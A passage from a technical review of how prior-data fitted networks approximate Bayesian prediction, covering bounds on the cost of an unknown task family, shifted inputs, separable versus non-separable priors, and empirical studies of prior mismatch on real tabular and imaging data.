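The minimax risk is the lowest worst-case error achievable when the family is known. $B$ is the largest value the functions can take, $\Delta$ is the least evidence that an average example provides against a wrong family, and $C$ is another constant of the same kind. The extra error from not knowing the family therefore shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. If a designer adds enough other families to reduce the true one's share from 50% to 1%, the first term becomes 99 times as large. With $\Delta=1$, about nine more examples bring it back down.

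The theorem assumes that the prior includes the true family and that each example, on average, provides at least a fixed amount $\Delta$ of evidence against every wrong family. If a wrong family makes almost the same predictions as the true one, $\Delta$ is small and many more examples are needed to tell them apart.

Wakayama and Suzuki tested this by training a 12-layer transformer on simulated linear, tanh and quadratic regressions, each with five inputs. They compared the network with two exact Bayesian predictors, one using the full prior and the other an oracle that knew which of the three families the task came from. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the mean squared errors were as follows.

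| Examples | Transformer | Exact Bayes, family unknown | Exact Bayes, family known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.15 | 18.03 | 4.06 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 1.74 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 0.156 | 0.109 | 0.013 |

Not knowing the family added about 14 to the error of exact Bayesian prediction after one example, 0.6 after three and 0.1 after five, when the error was still eight times the oracle's. The irrelevant parts of a broad prior can still add a lot of error in 1-shot tasks.

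### When only the inputs change

Wakayama and Suzuki also prove a bound with a Wasserstein distance in it, Theorem 3.4, which covers a change in the distribution of inputs. Let $G_P$ and $G_Q$ be the Bayes gap under the training inputs and the new inputs. In the simplest case,

$$|G_Q-G_P|\le2(B_M+B)(L_{\text{Bayes}}+L_M)\,\overline W_1,$$

where $B_M$ is the largest output of the network, $L_{\text{Bayes}}$ and $L_M$ are the Lipschitz constants of the Bayesian predictor and the network, and $\overline W_1$ is the distance between whole prompts, averaged over prompt lengths. The proof shows that the squared difference between the two predictors is Lipschitz and then applies the duality of inequality (1).

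The distance in this theorem limits only how much the quality of the network's imitation of Bayesian prediction can change. A network that imitated it perfectly at every input would have a Bayes gap of zero under any input distribution, although the right-hand side could still be large. The posterior variance may also change with the inputs, but that change is the same for every predictor.

The theorem requires the task distribution and the noise to stay the same. It therefore does not apply to the two priors for a mean, whose task distributions differ, or to pseudo-tasks with the wrong labelling rule. When the task distribution is fixed, unlabelled data can be enough to bound the distance. If every task function is $K$-Lipschitz, the distance between prompts is at most $2+K$ times the distance between single inputs.

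None of the paper's experiments tests Theorem 3.4, the result about shifted inputs, because the training and test inputs always come from the same normal distribution. The experiments do support the results about training and task families.

### When features reveal the labelling rule

In Wakayama and Suzuki's setting, all tasks share one distribution of inputs, so the inputs carry no information about the labelling rule. Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026) show in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* that common PFN priors lack this property. They call a prior separable if it draws the feature distribution and the labelling rule independently. Priors built on structural causal models are not separable, because the same random graph produces both. For a simple linear version with fixed noise, they prove that the product of two quantities is the same for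 every graph: the determinant of the features' covariance matrix, and the variance left in the label once the features are known. The features alone therefore indicate how noisy the labels are.

Mixing simulators can also make features and labelling rules dependent on each other. TabICL's prior, for example, uses neural networks as the functions in 70% of its datasets and trees in the other 30%. If the two kinds of dataset differ in both features and labelling rules, a dataset with features typical of the tree datasets is more likely to have tree-like labels. Kobialka and colleagues prove that a mixture of two separable priors is separable only if the two have the same prior over features or the same prior over labelling rules.

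This link can help, because it lets a PFN use the features of the query, or of additional unlabelled rows, as evidence about the labelling rule. Kobialka and colleagues trained a version of TabICL to use additional unlabelled rows. On real classification datasets with 16 to 96 labelled rows, it was 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate than a matching model that did not use them.

The link can do harm when the real task lies outside the prior. With enough examples, the posterior settles on the simulated process $p$ with the smallest KL divergence from the real one, $p_0$, and this divergence has two parts:

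$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}_{\text{features}}+\mathrm{KL}_{\text{labels}}.$$

A process can be selected because it matches the features well, even if it predicts the labels badly. Proposition 3 shows that the resulting loss in label fit has no upper limit. For the proof, Kobialka and colleagues take a real process in which the feature $X$ and the label $Y$ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The prior contains two processes, and $t$ can be any positive number.

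| Process | Mean of $X$ | Mean of $Y$ | KL for features | KL for labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | $\sqrt{2(t+1)}$ | 0 | $t+1$ | 0 |
| B | 0 | $\sqrt{2t}$ | 0 | $t$ |

Process A has the correct labelling rule, but B has the smaller total divergence, so the posterior concentrates on B. With $t=2$, the resulting predictions have a label mean of 2 when the true mean is 0. After 100 examples, the log-odds in favour of B average 100, with a standard deviation of about 32, so the posterior almost always favours B. A larger $t$ makes the predictions worse, but it also takes more examples for the posterior to favour B reliably.

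A separable prior avoids this failure. If it contained both feature distributions and both labelling rules, it would also contain their combinations, one of which is the real process. More generally, Kobialka and colleagues prove that under a separable prior, the process with the smallest total divergence also fits the labels as well as any process in the prior. For exact Bayesian prediction with many examples, a mismatch in features then does not worsen the choice of labelling rule, provided the divergence is finite.

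The same feature mismatch can therefore be harmless under one prior and harmful under another, and no measure of distance between features can distinguish the two cases. As a remedy, Kobialka and colleagues suggest drawing separate causal models for the features and the labels, although this would lose the gains from unlabelled rows. They do not know whether the priors of current PFNs help or hurt in practice. Finding out would require retraining a full-scale model on a separable version of its prior.

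### Prior mismatch on real data

Zhang, Maddix and colleagues (2025) point out in *MITRA* that PFNs trained only on simulated tables often do well on real ones. They built their own model by combining several priors, chosen for diversity, distinctiveness and performance on real tables. The last criterion means that real labels helped to choose the prior, even though the model trained only on simulated data.

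Türkmen, Kaya and colleagues (2026) tested resemblance most directly, in *Towards Evaluating Data Priors for Tabular Foundation Models*. They trained the same architecture in the same way on tasks from different published priors, then compared the models on real classification tasks. Similarity between datasets only partially explained how the models performed. Hülskamp and colleagues review this and two other attempts to score priors by their distance from real data, and describe the success as limited.

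Some evidence suggests that pseudo-tasks work better when they resemble real tasks. *Shaping the Prior* reports that its simulator, O'PRIOR, produces tables with more realistic dependence between variables, and that models trained on these tables perform better. Both improvements came from the same redesign, so the result doesn't show that the realism caused the better performance.

*From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior* (2026) measures coverage instead of average distance. A real benchmark task is covered if it lies close to at least one simulated task, relative to the spread of the simulated tasks. In the example with two priors, this measure would favour the broad prior, because a mean of 1 is well inside its range but ten standard deviations from the centre of the narrow prior. The paper notes that structural similarity is only one possible explanation for transfer.

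*Per-Bundle Statistical Limits and Learned-Prior Inversion in Multiplexed X-ray Imaging* (Besson, 2026) gives an example of a prior that is too narrow. It studies a CT scanner in which three X-ray sources share one detector, so software has to separate their overlapping signals. On simulated measurements built from one patient's scan, a network trained on the same anatomy produced estimates for the hardest of the three paths with less noise than the theoretical minimum for an unbiased estimate from an ordinary scan at the same dose. Besson attributes this to the learned prior, not to a better use of the measurements, and reports that a learned prior failed on data unlike its training data. The narrow prior for a mean behaves the same way. No unbiased estimate from five observations can have an error below 0.20, but the narrow prior has an error of 0.003 when the real mean is 0.05 and 0.91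 when it is 1.

Mismatch can also bias estimates of cause and effect. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) points out that a simulator sets a prior on the size of a treatment's effect, even if its designer never chose one. If that prior differs from the truth, it can systematically shift the estimated effect, a problem the paper calls "prior-induced confounding bias". A user could mistake the shift for a real effect of the treatment.

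Adding real tables to the training data gives some probability to tasks that the simulator might miss. *FTFM* does this with a public collection of 123 tables, after removing 15 that overlapped with the test benchmarks. The remaining 108 can supply many training tasks, but they cover only the kinds of data that people have published.
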